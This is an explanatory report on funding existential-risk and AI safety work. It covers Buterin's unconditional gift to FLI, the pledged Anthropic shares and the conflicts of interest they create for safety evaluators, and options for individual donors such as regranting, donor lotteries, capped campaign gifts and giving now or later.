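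FLI did not immediately answer CoinDesk's questions about the post. Buterin himself reported FLI's main defence, that AI is advancing too quickly for slower methods and that someone has to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. Cumming had similarly said two years earlier that FLI's efforts "pale in comparison to the financial backing of Big Tech's anti-regulation push". Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board, had said in late 2023 that he would put more money into regulation and lobbying because safety research would not be ready in time.

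Part of Buterin's argument describes FLI's position accurately. FLI has supported government licences for AI development and limits on open-source models, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Politico that such rules could protect the leading companies from competition. The last step, in which one company gains control, is much harder to attribute to FLI, which campaigned for a pause that would have applied to every leading laboratory and refuses donations from AI companies. Buterin also praised its recent declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI and its research on avoiding concentrated power. He has since continued the argument with others. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* describes a December 2026 essay in which he rejects a plan, discussed by the writer Scott Alexander, for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead.

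His alternative also has limits. Air filters would protect people from an engineered virus even if every safeguard in an AI model failed, which is an advantage over FLI's approach. But they would do nothing about an AI system that its developers could no longer control, and defensive technology alone seems unlikely to slow companies that are racing each other. A funder worried about both dangers could reasonably pay for both kinds of work.

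### Whether he should have set conditions

Buterin has no legal means of changing FLI's direction. FLI's *Finances* calls his gift "unconditional" and states that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The plan he saw in 2021 was a proposal rather than a contract, and FLI's accounts list no donor-restricted funds.

FLI argues that this protects its independence. It can oppose large companies without worrying about losing their money, and it cannot lose Buterin's support by disagreeing with him. The groups that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 lacked this protection when Moskovitz changed his mind about their subjects. An unconditional gift also lets a charity respond to events. In 2021 few people expected AI to advance as fast as it did, so a fixed division of the money between nuclear, biological and AI risks would soon have looked out of date.

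A charity that is independent of its donor can still have ties to the industry. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, although FLI says that he votes as one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. Independence also doesn't improve a charity's judgement. An organisation that has to raise money every year must keep persuading outsiders that its work is worthwhile, but FLI did almost no fundraising in 2025.

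CryptoRelief's half of the tokens shows the risk of committing money to a narrow purpose. The fund had promised to spend everything on Covid relief in India, where the law restricts foreign donations. DL News found that after nearly two years, only $58 million of the $464 million had reached charities. By then the emergency had passed. CryptoRelief then widened its purpose to improving Indian healthcare.

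CryptoRelief had also returned $100 million, more than a fifth of what it had raised, to Buterin, who could spend the money faster because he was a foreigner. CoinDesk's *Buterin to Use Returned $100M From SHIB Donation for COVID Projects Worldwide* (2022) reports that he wanted to support riskier Covid projects around the world. He regained control of the money only because CryptoRelief's organisers chose to return it.

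A condition on Buterin's gift to FLI could have prevented the disagreement only if it had restricted the methods FLI could use. A requirement to spend the money on reducing existential risks would probably have allowed FLI's political campaigns, because FLI believes regulation is the best way to reduce the risk from AI. In 2021, Buterin may not have known which methods he would come to dislike.

A rule based on the amount would have been more useful. Buterin was willing to trust FLI with perhaps $25 million and ended up giving it 20 times as much. He could have let FLI keep the first $25 million without conditions and asked it either to agree with him on how to use the rest or to divide the rest among several charities. If the gift had been worth what he expected, FLI would have received the same money on the same terms.

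But Buterin was in a hurry, and if the price had collapsed during a few weeks of negotiation, the tokens might have lost more value than the conditions were worth. He could have avoided this delay by putting the tokens into a donor-advised fund that accepted them, letting the fund sell them, and recommending grants over several years. FLI later moved much of the money into such a fund itself, so FLI presumably has the right to recommend those grants.

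## Anthropic shares: founders' pledges, matched staff gifts and conflicts of interest

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valued at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders, its staff and the company itself have promised around 3 billion shares to charity or other public purposes. At the offer price of $83, those shares are worth about $249 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expected to commit just over $1 billion to AI safety in all of 2026. Little of the new money can become available before the spring of 2027, and the largest part is a promise the founders can withdraw.

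### Four pools of shares

The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), they hold roughly 1.69 billion shares between them, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic adds to their gifts. The company has put 5% of its shares into the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. A few early investors who already fund existential-risk work hold the remaining pool of shares. The table leaves this pool out because their stakes are hard to value.

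| Pool | Shares (millions) | At $83, the offer price | At $87.64, the close on 23 November | At $41.50, half the offer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1,352 | $112 billion | $118 billion | $56 billion |
| Staff pledges | 242 | $20 billion | $21 billion | $10 billion |
| Company match on staff pledges | 558 | $46 billion | $49 billion | $23 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | $70 billion | $74 billion | $35 billion |
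| **Total (before rounding)** | **2,999** | **$249 billion** | **$263 billion** | **$124 billion** |

The two staff rows are estimates based on a calculation by the news site TechCrunch, which Canelakes reports, that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. Anthropic puts the pledges and the fund together at roughly 20% of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The table's total is closer to 18% of the company's share count at the end of June. Staff may have pledged more than TechCrunch thought, or Anthropic may have rounded up.

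Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were among the early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. They have not named the non-profit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has sold the shares or which causes will get the money.

Jaan Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic. A 0.1% holding would be worth about $1.5 billion at the offer price, more than Longterm Wiki's rough estimate of his fortune. If he has kept even a small stake, he could give far more through the Survival and Flourishing Fund than he does now. FTX's former stake won't fund the field, because the bankruptcy estate sold it to commercial investors in 2024.

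### How the staff match works

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. Under the plan documents that Canelakes describes, the company gives three shares for each one donated by employees who joined by 2024, up to half of their holdings. For later hires, it matches donations one for one, up to a quarter of their holdings. The co-founders do not qualify.

Suppose two employees each hold $10 million of stock and give as much as the match covers.

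| | Joined by 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $5.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Anthropic adds | $15.0 million | $2.5 million |
| **Charities receive** | **$20.0 million** | **$5.0 million** |
| Employee keeps | $5.0 million | $7.5 million |

The early employee gives twice as much as the later one, and charities receive four times as much. Selling $5 million of stock would leave her with about $3.1 million, by the tax figures worked out earlier for a Californian whose shares cost nothing. She therefore gives up at most about $3.1 million to send charities $20 million, and any tax deduction would reduce that amount. Few donors get such favourable terms, but each dollar she gives beyond the first $5 million brings charities only one dollar.

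TechCrunch's two figures imply an average match of about 2.3 to one. If every pledge qualifies for one rate or the other, roughly $15 billion of the $23 billion came from people who joined by 2024 and $8 billion from later hires. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in November 2026. If half of them made all the pledges, the average pledge is nearly $9 million, or about $29 million with the match. Pledges probably vary widely in size, because the earliest staff received shares when the company was worth a small fraction of its current value. A few hundred people may therefore decide where most of this money goes.

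Anthropic makes the match in Class N shares, which have no voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer. A charity should therefore be able to sell them at the normal market price.

### What it costs other shareholders

Anthropic spends no cash when it gives shares away, but every other share then represents a smaller part of the business. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic listed this cost as a non-cash expense in the figures it gave prospective investors. Such an expense depends on the share price on the day the company records it, so the number of shares given away is a better guide to what other owners lose.

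Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares to the Public Benefit Fund, 5% of its fully diluted total at the end of June, which includes shares promised but not yet issued. TechCrunch estimates that the staff match would take another 558 million, or 3.3%. Together they would come to about 8% of the company, worth $117 billion at the offer price, so an investor with $1,000 of Anthropic stock in effect gives up about $80.

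People who bought shares when Anthropic went public had little reason to complain, because the company had disclosed both schemes and they could offer less for the shares. Earlier investors and staff who do not donate bear more of the cost. They benefit if the match helps Anthropic hire and keep people who care about giving, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

The fund could also grow. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, so the first increase could come at about $124.50 a share. At that price the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion, and an extra 2% would add about $42 billion. A 50% rise in the share price would slightly more than double the fund's value if the board added the shares.

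### What is binding, and when the shares can move

A gift is final once the donor has transferred the asset. Shares that employees have already put into donor-advised funds are therefore final gifts, though the money may take years to reach working charities. The $23 billion estimate may also include shares that staff have promised but still own.

The founders' pledge is much weaker. Anthropic's filing describes it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They could give directly to charities, or to private foundations and donor-advised funds. American courts have sometimes enforced a pledge when a charity had relied on it, for example by starting a building, but the founders have not named a charity that could bring such a claim. A founder who backed out would face only damage to their reputation.

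Anthropic has moved shares into the Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. It chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to non-profits or direct payments to particular groups of people. A charity would have had to use the shares for charitable purposes whatever Anthropic later wanted. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts. It has not yet announced who will oversee the fund or when it will start paying out, and until it does, the $70 billion is closer to a corporate reserve than to a completed donation.

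Lock-up agreements, which stop insiders from selling straight after a flotation, delay the rest. Most holders must wait up to 180 days from 18 November 2026, to 17 May 2027, though the period could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Pollard found that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares before the spring. The founders must wait up to 365 days, or until the results for the third quarter of 2027, but they can release a portion after about 180 days.

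Opinions differ on whether the founders will honour their pledges. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, warned in Transformer that people's values drift, and that this has happened to leading figures in the movement. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of the movement, nevertheless expects Anthropic's staff mostly to keep their pledges. So does David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy, who thinks that people with this much money have little else to do with it. Moskovitz is an encouraging precedent, since he and Tuna set up Good Ventures in 2011, before Facebook's flotation, and have given away billions. But the field now depends on seven founders, not one couple, and on each of them giving away about $16 billion.

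### Giving away shares without giving up control

Founders often delay large gifts of stock because they would lose votes. Anthropic's founders avoid this through the Founder LLC, a company they jointly own. It holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, however much ordinary stock the founders keep. A founder remains a member of the LLC while they hold at least 2% of the Class A shares they had when Anthropic went public. Each founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares, more than the 80% they have pledged, and still help to run Anthropic.

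Their power is limited because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the board.

Charities that receive shares will have very little influence over the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies in the listing documents, which permanently authorise Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to vote the shares that two charity funds hold. *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026) also reports that he can vote these shares. The funds can profit from their shares but cannot use them to press Anthropic to be more careful.

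This arrangement makes early giving easier for the founders and does not hurt a charity that plans to sell its shares at once. It does hurt an endowment that wants to keep its shares and act as a responsible owner, because the endowment would bear the full financial risk of holding them without any say in how Anthropic handles the dangers the endowment exists to reduce.

### Depending on one share price

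Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the combined value of the four commitments in the table by about $3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 on their third, which reduced the commitments' combined value by about $72 billion, nine times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

Estimates of the founders' pledge have moved just as far, but upward. In March 2026 Transformer put it at $37.8 billion, based on a funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By October, Sataua put it at $79 billion, and the flotation raised it to $112 billion. A charity that had planned around any of these figures would have been badly wrong within months.

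If the shares fell 80% below the offer price, to $16.60, the founders' pledge would still be worth $22 billion and the staff gifts and match $13 billion, which is a lot of money by the standards of this field. Charities that had hired people in expectation of a higher price would suffer most, as FTX's grantees did. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio and was early to write about the coming donations, points out that, unlike in FTX's case, a collapse of the AI industry would not let anyone claw back gifts of honestly earned shares. Charities would lose donations they had hoped for but would not have to return money they had already spent.

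A fall in the value of Anthropic shares would also hit several donors at once. An organisation with grants from Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and twenty Anthropic engineers may lose much of its income in a single month, even if its funding looks well diversified.

One argument for keeping some AI shares anyway is that they should do well if AI advances faster than people expect, which is when safety work will be more urgent and the field will most need money. If progress stalls, the shares will fall, but the field will need less. This argument is reasonable for AI shares in general but much weaker for those of one company, because a rival could easily overtake Anthropic while AI as a whole advanced quickly. On 23 November, the Nasdaq index rose about 6% after Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive, while Anthropic fell 1.4%, though one day proves little. A charity that wanted this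 kind of protection would do better to sell most of its Anthropic stock and buy shares in a range of AI companies.

The shares should be far easier to sell than the tokens Buterin gave to charities. The staff gifts and the match total about 800 million shares, and Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold 980 million in a single offering, above the price range they had first marketed. But the price would probably drop if every holder sold in the week the lock-up ended. The values in the table assume no such drop.

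### Which causes the money may reach

There is little evidence of what staff will support, and most of it is indirect. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Anthropic clearly has more committed effective altruists than its rivals. But 30 people are less than 1% of its current staff, and some of them were recruiters who may have gone for work.

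Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the researcher Amanda Askell have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Transformer wrote that dozens of their colleagues, and possibly hundreds, had almost certainly signed it too, but this is a guess. Many signatories give to global health, so signing is weak evidence of interest in existential risk. The Amodeis have also distanced themselves from the movement.

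Political donations are easier to count. By March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four candidates, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, whom supporters promote as champions of AI safety. The company itself has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The employees' gifts show that some staff care a lot about AI policy, but $401,250 is tiny next to $23 billion, and people may not choose charities the way they choose candidates.

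There are only hints about where the founders will give. Dario Amodei explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, where he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". That suggests he may give to reduce inequality as well as to make AI safe. Pollard reports remarks by the US Treasury Secretary that at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children.

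Anthropic's own gifts have so far gone mainly to causes other than existential risk. It has committed $200 million to research and action on how AI affects jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in non-profits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, where the first recipients included a food bank and a winter shelter. Its example of what the Public Benefit Fund might do also concerns workers harmed by AI. Anthropic does most of its safety research in-house, so the fund may become one of the largest sources of philanthropic money in the world and still add little to independent work on existential risk.

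Staff gifts are more likely to reach that work. If staff pledges and the match are worth $66 billion, their value at the offer price, and donors spend them evenly over ten years, a tenth of the money would give AI safety about $660 million a year. That is nearly two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Three-tenths would provide about $2 billion a year. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but the field would change a great deal even if most employees preferred to fund other causes, such as malaria nets.

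Charities in other fields are preparing as well. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected much more funding for this kind of work. GiveDirectly has stockpiled mobile phones, which cost about $15 each, so it can send cash to many more poor households. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expected a good deal of new support for animal advocacy, though he had spoken to only a couple of Anthropic employees.

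### Why these donations create a conflict of interest

In February 2026 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing dangerous AI capabilities. The new version recommended that leading developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and required that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, then noted on the LessWrong forum that many Anthropic employees are friends with people in AI safety, and that their donations could become a major source of income for the same non-profits that might do the reviewing. Karnofsky himself co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

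A group that holds Anthropic shares has the clearest conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator holds $20 million of them in its reserves and is about to publish findings that would lower the share price by 10%. Publishing would cost it $2 million. If it had sold the shares when it received them, publishing would not affect its reserves, but it might still hesitate if it hoped Anthropic's staff would fund half of next year's budget.

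Donors can also skew the debate by choosing which groups to fund. If they fund ten groups that work with AI companies and none that want to stop those companies, the public will hear mostly one side, even if all ten groups are honest. Transformer quotes a forum user who expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer itself thought that little would go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or to PauseAI, which wants to halt the race to build more powerful systems. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests.

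Elmore's accusation is hard to test. Coefficient Giving could have turned PauseAI down because it expected the campaign to fail, or because Moskovitz worries about how his grantees behave. Tallinn's giving shows that owning shares in an AI company does not stop everyone from funding its critics. He invested in Anthropic, yet he helps to fund MIRI and sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause. But he was worried about AI long before Anthropic existed and has never depended on it for a salary, so he may be a poor guide to how its engineers will give.

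Shared beliefs may matter more than money. Many people at the organisations that watch Anthropic already see AI much as its staff do. They have read the same authors and worked in the same small field. A donor with those views can give in good faith to the groups that seem most sensible, which will be the ones that agree with the donor. Karnofsky has argued for work that helps companies take more precautions without slowing them down. That may well be the best approach available, but it also costs shareholders the least.

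Others think the benefits outweigh these dangers. Wenar was very enthusiastic about AI workers using their wealth to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than anyone. There is also enough money to support groups that no one currently funds, and a well-staffed evaluator whose donors have conflicts of interest may find more problems than one that is short of money. Wenar still doubted that companies could resist competitive pressure without some way of holding the whole industry to account, and donations from inside the industry can't provide that.

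### Rules that reduce the conflict

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, from their executives and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that in practice it is stricter and has declined donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. This is less of a problem for Epoch, which mainly tracks what AI can do, than it would be for METR, whose findings could embarrass a company or delay a product. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the staff of leading AI companies when Transformer checked in March 2026.

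The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, has the strictest of these rules. It rejects corporate gifts from companies that develop or deploy the most advanced AI, and currently also personal gifts from their employees. But Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main funders invested in Anthropic. Tarbell's rules do not cover indirect ties like this, and a charity that refused all money with such ties would have to give up most of the funding in the field.

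Donor-advised funds make these rules harder to apply, because donors can recommend grants anonymously. An evaluator that refuses gifts from Anthropic's staff must therefore ask the fund where the money came from or turn down all anonymous grants. Anonymity does stop a charity from setting out to please its donors, though in a field this small, people will often guess who the donors are.

Selling shares promptly deals with the conflict of interest that comes from owning them and also protects a charity's budget. A safety group could adopt a rule to sell any AI company shares within, say, five days of being free to do so, whatever it thinks of the price. The rule should be automatic, because an evaluator that chooses when to sell might do so just before it publishes bad news, which would look terrible and could break insider trading law. A group whose shares are subject to a lock-up cannot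 sell them until it ends, and should probably not review the company until then.

Moskovitz and Tuna have given up any personal profit from their Anthropic stake, so nobody can fairly accuse them of making grants to enrich themselves. But if the non-profit that took the stake has kept the shares and also pays for safety work, it has more to give away when Anthropic prospers. Moskovitz and Tuna could remove most of the remaining doubt about a conflict of interest by naming the non-profit and saying whether it has sold the shares.

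Professional advisers can act as a buffer between Anthropic employees and the groups that evaluate the company. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project all help large donors give to AI safety, as Coefficient Giving does. If two hundred Anthropic engineers pay into a common fund and its managers choose the grants, no single engineer can threaten to withdraw support from an evaluator. But the managers still have to keep the engineers content, and a few advisers would end up making most of the decisions in a field that already relies too much on one grantmaker.

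Money from people with no stake in AI companies would help most, because a group can publish harsh findings more easily if it can survive losing donors it offends. Lightcone's plan to take no more than about 40% of its income from AI company staff follows this reasoning. Under the same limit, a group with a $10 million budget would have to raise at least $6 million elsewhere, which is difficult when so much of the field's other money comes from early investors in Anthropic.

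## Personal donations: what individuals can fund that large foundations do not

Most people who donate to existential-risk work give from a salary and own no shares in an AI company. Coefficient Giving expected to commit about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, an amount individual donors cannot match. The argument for giving anyway is that individuals can act quickly on personal knowledge and can support projects and election candidates that a foundation will not fund or is not allowed to fund.

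### Pledges, earning to give and pooled funds

About 10,000 people have signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. Some go further and "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio did this until 2022. Kaufman's *Donations* shows that he and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away $400,000 of their $782,000 income in 2021, when he worked for a large technology company. In 2025 they gave $142,484, or 81% of a much smaller income. He thinks changing jobs was worth the lost donations, because many projects need dedicated people more than money.

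A donor with $2,000 cannot sensibly spend a week investigating research groups. A pooled fund combines many such gifts and lets experienced grantmakers choose where the money goes. EA Funds, which runs several, argues that its staff hear about projects too new to attract attention, can compare them with thousands of earlier applications, and can check and pay grants more cheaply than one person could. It concedes that a few well-connected donors may do better alone.

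The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the best-known pooled fund in this field. From 2017 onwards it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. Its giving fell from $5 million or $6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund, and EA Funds closed it in August 2026. The outgoing managers attributed this partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. A pooled fund can therefore be as cautious as a foundation, because the charity that houses it is responsible for every grant.

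The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to make grants mostly below $150,000. It started with about $1 million and had published no grants by 1 November 2026. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to any donor (*Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*). Small donors have fewer pooled funds to choose from while the field's total budget is growing fastest.

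### Regranting through Manifund

Like FTX's Future Fund, Manifund gives regrantors their own budgets and lets each decide alone what to fund. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in the 2025 programme. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants in that cycle, which ran into mid-2026, and includes the regrantors' reasons for many of them. The average grant was about $14,000. Forethought, which studies how society might handle superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Some of the smallest grants paid a few hundred dollars for travel.

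Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Someone who knows a few projects very well can fund only the best of them.

Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a research group that started in 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the early grant had bought shares, they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date. But this measures how much a later funder paid, which may differ greatly from how much good the group does. Manifund also picked the example afterwards from more than 300 grants. Still, the regrantors found people whom the largest funder in the field would back heavily three years later.

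Manifund asks donors to add 5% for its running costs. It recommends regranting for donors who earn to give at least $50,000 a year and care about AI safety but do not know the field well.

### How a donor lottery works

A donor lottery gives one small donor, chosen at random, enough money to make careful research worthwhile. Several effective altruism organisations have run donor lotteries.

Suppose 20 people each give $5,000 to a charity, making a pot of $100,000. The charity draws one name, and that person recommends where the whole pot should go. Each entrant has a 5% chance of directing $100,000, so on average each still directs $5,000.

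Suppose that 40 hours of research would help a donor do 30% more good, and that donors value their time at $50 an hour. The research then takes $2,000 worth of time. For someone giving $5,000 alone, the improvement is worth only $1,500, so the research is not worth doing. For the lottery winner, the improvement is worth $30,000. Before the draw, each entrant expects to spend $100 worth of time (5% of $2,000) and gain an improvement worth $1,500.

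Entrants do not need to trust each other's judgement, because their own chance of directing the pot is the same whoever else takes part. If someone with poor judgement wins, the other 19 have lost only a fair gamble. The lottery does little for people who would give the pot straight to a pooled fund. It also leaves the 19 who lose with no grant of their own to follow and learn from.

### Projects that large funders avoid

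Foundations turn down some projects for reasons that have little to do with merit. They may fear that a grant will look partisan, or that they will have to answer for what the recipient does next. The second fear was one of Moskovitz's reasons for dropping whole subjects in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) procedure requires only one enthusiastic evaluator, but the company that runs its rounds admitted that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go ahead in 2026, according to Manifund. The company now asks a panel of nine outside organisations for advice on disputed grants.

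Lightcone Infrastructure had to rely mainly on individuals for its 2026 budget, and four of Manifund's regrantors gave it a total of $135,000. Two of them, Lauren Mangla and Thomas Larsen, mentioned that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. A third, Marius Hobbhahn, gave it about half of his remaining budget, although he had meant to fund individual researchers.

A project that several well-informed funders have rejected may be bad, so a donor needs to know why they rejected it. The regrantor Neel Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship because he thought it had "fallen through the cracks", which suggests that other funders had overlooked it rather than rejected it.

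Large donors can also change their minds. In July 2026 Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, announced Lightcone Commons, which advises donors through a faster version of SFF's procedure. Lightcone expected the first round to distribute about $45 million. The tentative funders included Tallinn, with $10 million, and Moskovitz, with about $5 million. Two years earlier, Moskovitz's foundation had stopped funding some work connected with Lightcone's community. The scheme adds a fee of up to 3%, so a round of that size could bring in as much as $1.3 million before costs, nearly what Lightcone's public appeal had raised by June. The individuals who gave that winter may have mattered most by keeping Lightcone open until July.

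### Capped gifts to election candidates

US law bars charities and private foundations from supporting candidates for office. In the 2026 congressional elections, it limited each person's gifts to a candidate to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, so Moskovitz could give a candidate no more than an engineer could. Only citizens and permanent residents may donate. Kaufman notes that these rules also prevent donors from using pooled funds for political gifts, which are not tax-deductible.

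Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, urged readers to give the full $7,000 to a New York state legislator who was running for the House of Representatives. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill that would make developers of the largest AI models follow safety plans and report serious incidents. Neyman argued that billionaires already covered the best technical research, whereas a campaign needed many separate donors. He estimated the effect of a gift as follows:

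1. Bores had a 1.6% chance of losing the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. The campaign could gain a vote for about $300, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. That works out at about $190,000 for each percentage point added to his chance of winning.
3. Money given on the day he announced was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because strong early fundraising attracts endorsements. This cut the cost to about $75,000.
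4. A well-funded Bores might provoke the AI industry to spend more against him, which raised the cost again to about $85,000.

On these figures, $7,000 given on the first day added about 0.08 percentage points to Bores's chance of winning. Neyman also guessed that electing Bores would reduce existential risk by 1 in 5,000. He assumed that existential risk would be five percentage points lower if the government made wise decisions rather than unwise ones, that Congress accounts for a tenth of this difference, that Bores would make Congress 2% better, and that his later career might double the effect. Together, the two estimates imply that one donor's $7,000 would reduce existential risk by about one in six million.

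The estimate of votes was rough, and Neyman warned that the $300 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate of what Bores would achieve is much weaker, because nobody can check any of its four numbers. Even so, Neyman later judged gifts to Bores about 25 times as good as gifts to charities like the Long-Term Future Fund. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, two months before the primary, Neyman still thought $3,500 would add slightly more than 0.04 points to Bores's chances.

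Bores lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, spent $19 million supporting Bores and $8 million opposing him (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). More than 5,400 people would have had to give the primary maximum to match the $19 million. Neyman had estimated that early gifts to the campaign did about four times as much per dollar as super PAC spending, but even then the $19 million was equivalent to nearly 1,400 early gifts of the maximum amount. The cap limits what very rich donors can give a candidate directly, but they can still dominate the race through super PACs.

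Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so the benefit of electing Bores over Lasher may have been smaller than Bores's donors assumed. However, Bores had more technical expertise and had made AI safety his first priority.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed AI safety bill SB 1047, did better, winning Nancy Pelosi's old seat in November, as CBS News reported in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Kaufman and Wise had given $14,000 to each man, the maximum for a couple. But Zhou and Gilman (2026) report in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* that campaign filings show at least $18 million spent to back Wiener and $5 million to back his opponent. The couple's gift can hardly have decided that race. Gifts that change the odds by less than a tenth of a percentage point could be excellent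 or worthless, and nobody can tell which from one defeat and one victory.

Political giving can also hurt a donor's chances of getting a government job. Donations are public, and Neyman thought there was an even chance that a present or future administration would hold them against job applicants. If one did, he estimated a 20% chance that a gift would keep a technical researcher who was seriously seeking a government job from getting one, and a 40% chance for a policy researcher. These figures already allow for applicants who would have failed anyway. He advised people seriously seeking federal jobs not to give. For most AI safety researchers with no recent record of Democratic donations, he thought a gift of about $250 would do too little good to justify the risk.

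Donations may also provoke a spending race that the AI industry can better afford. The industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both sides were spending partly to send a message to other politicians. Supporters of regulation want to show legislators that they will have help if the industry attacks them, but Bores's defeat made that less convincing.

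### Giving now or later

Kaufman and Wise gave 81% of their income in 2025 partly because they expected other people's donations to rise. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagines a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor has $200,000 and could give half in each year or all of it now. Moving the second $100,000 forward adds 9% to this year's budget and takes only 1% from next year's.

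A simple model extends this to a whole field. In it, the good done by one more dollar is inversely proportional to the field's budget. If the budget doubles in two years, a dollar given then does half as much good as a dollar given today. If the budget grows fivefold in that time, the dollar does a fifth as much. To do as much good by waiting, a donor would have to earn 41% a year on the money in the first case and 124% a year in the second.

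Savings earn a return, and the other assumptions may be wrong. The table shows what happens to a dollar that a donor invests at 7% a year and gives after two years.

| What happens over the two years | Growth means the budget doubles | Growth means it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| The budget grows as expected | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| The budget grows and the number of good projects doubles | 1.14 | 0.46 |
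| 50% chance of growth, 50% chance of no change | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 50% chance of growth, 50% chance that the budget halves | 1.43 | 1.26 |

A figure above 1 means waiting does more good. Ordinary investment returns barely matter if the money is certain to arrive. Uncertainty about whether it will arrive weakens the case for giving now, but giving now is still better as long as the budget does not shrink. With the same returns, giving now remains better if the chance of a doubling is above 25% or the chance of fivefold growth is above 16%.

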